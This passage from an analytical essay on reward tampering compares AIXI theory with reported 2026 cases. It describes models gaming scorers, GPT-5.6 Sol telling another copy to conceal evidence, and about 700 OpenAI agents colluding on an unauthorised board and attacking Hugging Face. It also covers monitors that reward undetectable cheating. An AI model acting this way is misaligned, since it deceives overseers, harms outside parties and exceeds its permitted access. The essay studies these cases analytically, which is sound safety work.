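The paper also proves that an optimal agent in this position would always tamper, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker would if it were certain that the delusion box existed. But in the experiment, a high grade was always one of the outputs the models might produce, and training made rewarded outputs more likely, so the models didn't need to plan or discover a hidden button. The experiment used two small models and three simple tasks. It shows that training can produce AIXI's choice when tampering is this easy, but not how often training would lead to tampering that is more difficult.

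### Larger cases in 2026

METR (2026) evaluated a much more capable OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating:

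| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

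Sol also hid some of its misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. AIXI would likewise hide pictures of smiles from its designers if discovery might reduce its reward. METR found it reassuring that people had noticed this behaviour, because it suggested that they would also notice worse behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. If later models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

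A larger case followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

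According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat throughout the evaluation. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. The attack grew out of this effort, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

The agents appear to have been pursuing the score. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of their discussion was about how to pass "impossible" challenges by deceiving the automatic scorer. The investigators found that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. The agents feared that a second check would disqualify them for taking a shortcut. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, OpenAI said that its scorer contained no such check,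 so days of effort did not improve the score.

This resembles the agent that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe, which investigates what its reward depends on. The "impossible" challenges also fit Ring and Orseau's analysis of the delusion box, in which an agent with nothing to gain from honest work has the strongest reason to tamper. But the investigators considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers, with much worse judgement, so the agents were far from AIXI's ideal planning. The investigators also used AI to review the enormous volume of records and heavily qualified their conclusions.

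### Habits and the wish for reward

None of this proves that the models want reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that in most reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and that these may have nothing to do with wanting reward. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish may come to care about rubbish, or may only acquire habits that get it picked up. If it cared about rubbish and could foresee the effects of training, it might avoid a button that gave it reward, because pressing the button would train it to care about something else.

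Suppose a coding model in training works honestly in 99 of 100 attempts, for a reward of 0.6 each, and cheats once, for a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.604. A common training method makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, so the model will cheat more often. If it had never cheated, the higher reward for cheating would have had no effect on it. AIXI could work out that cheating might earn a higher reward before trying it.

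o3 cheated on METR's tests even though they gave it no reward for a high score. METR takes this as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did bring reward, and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks.

MIRI recounts an odder case in which OpenAI scored outputs during training with a model that gave higher scores to mentions of goblins and similar creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on their outputs, until several kept bringing up such creatures. This looks like a habit, because a model pursuing reward would have a reason to mention goblins only where it expected to be scored.

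The Hugging Face incident is harder to explain as simple habit, because the agents adjusted their plans to what they believed about the scorer. But a model could still have learned to aim for a passing score without caring about the reward that came with that score in training. This distinction matters more to anyone predicting what such agents would do with direct access to their reward than to the people whose systems the agents attacked.

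Turner's objection could stop applying to AIQI. AIQI doesn't use a model of the world to predict that a button might bring reward, so it fits his description better than AIXI does. But it never stops taking random actions. If honest work brings a reward of 0.6 per step, holding the button brings 1, and Kim and Lee's theorem puts AIQI within 0.1 of the best achievable reward, then AIQI can't keep choosing honest work while the button remains within reach. Turner's argument is strongest when training ends before the agent finds the button.

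### Does understanding human values make the problem easier?

In October 2023, *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, by the researcher Matthew Barnett, started a debate about what language models meant for the older arguments. Barnett wrote that researchers at MIRI had described it as very hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones as well as people can. GPT-4 could nearly do this in ordinary cases, and anyone could ask it for a judgement. Barnett claimed that this part of the problem had therefore proved easier than MIRI had suggested. He didn't claim that this made AI safe, or that MIRI had expected machines never to understand people.

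Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others replied that he had misread the argument. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it pursue them. Bensinger's 2013 essay about the genie that knows but doesn't care supports their account. The o3 results also support their argument, since the same model recognised the user's intention and planned to act against it.

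But Bensinger's essay also assumed that programmers would have to write a machine's first goal before the machine understood human values. Language models learn about people in pretraining, before developers train them to act, so that training can use what they already know. Barnett is right that this removes one of the older obstacles.

How much a language model's judgement helps depends on how accurate it stays when another system searches for ways to satisfy it. Suppose the model wrongly gives top marks to one bad plan in 10,000. A person who tries a few plans will probably never see the mistake, but a planner that submits a million bad plans will find about 100 that get top marks. If it also finds 50 good plans that get top marks, two-thirds of the top-scoring plans are bad.

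METR raises the same concern about training. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating discourages cheating, but it also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR suggests correcting the scoring code instead, so the exploit no longer works. It also accepts that more training to follow instructions, in more varied situations, might be enough. Those who agree with Barnett can point out that such training already works most of the time, and that developers don't have to let a planner search without limit for the judge's mistakes.

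### How much of the argument about AIXI carries over

The tests give real examples of systems that know what was intended but do not act on it. In AIXI, this behaviour was only a consequence of the definition. The tests also weaken Loosemore's claim that such a machine would be too incoherent to become capable, since METR found the most cheating in one of the most capable models it had tested.

These cases provide little evidence about whether an advanced agent would secure its reward for the long term and stop people from interfering. METR's tasks gave o3 and Sol a score to raise, but no lasting source of reward to protect. In 2025, METR considered the cheating it had seen fairly harmless because it was easy to notice. A year later, it still thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was low more because models had limited capabilities than because they were well aligned. The lack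 of a takeover attempt by such models is therefore weak evidence about what a more capable one would do.

The evidence counts against treating current models as small copies of AIXI. They usually do what users want, and the wording of a prompt can change how often they cheat, even when it barely changes what they would gain by cheating. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 often described its cheating openly, though AIXI would do so only if openness didn't reduce its expected reward. Developers can also change a model's behaviour by retraining it, whereas AIXI's goal stays the same whatever it learns.
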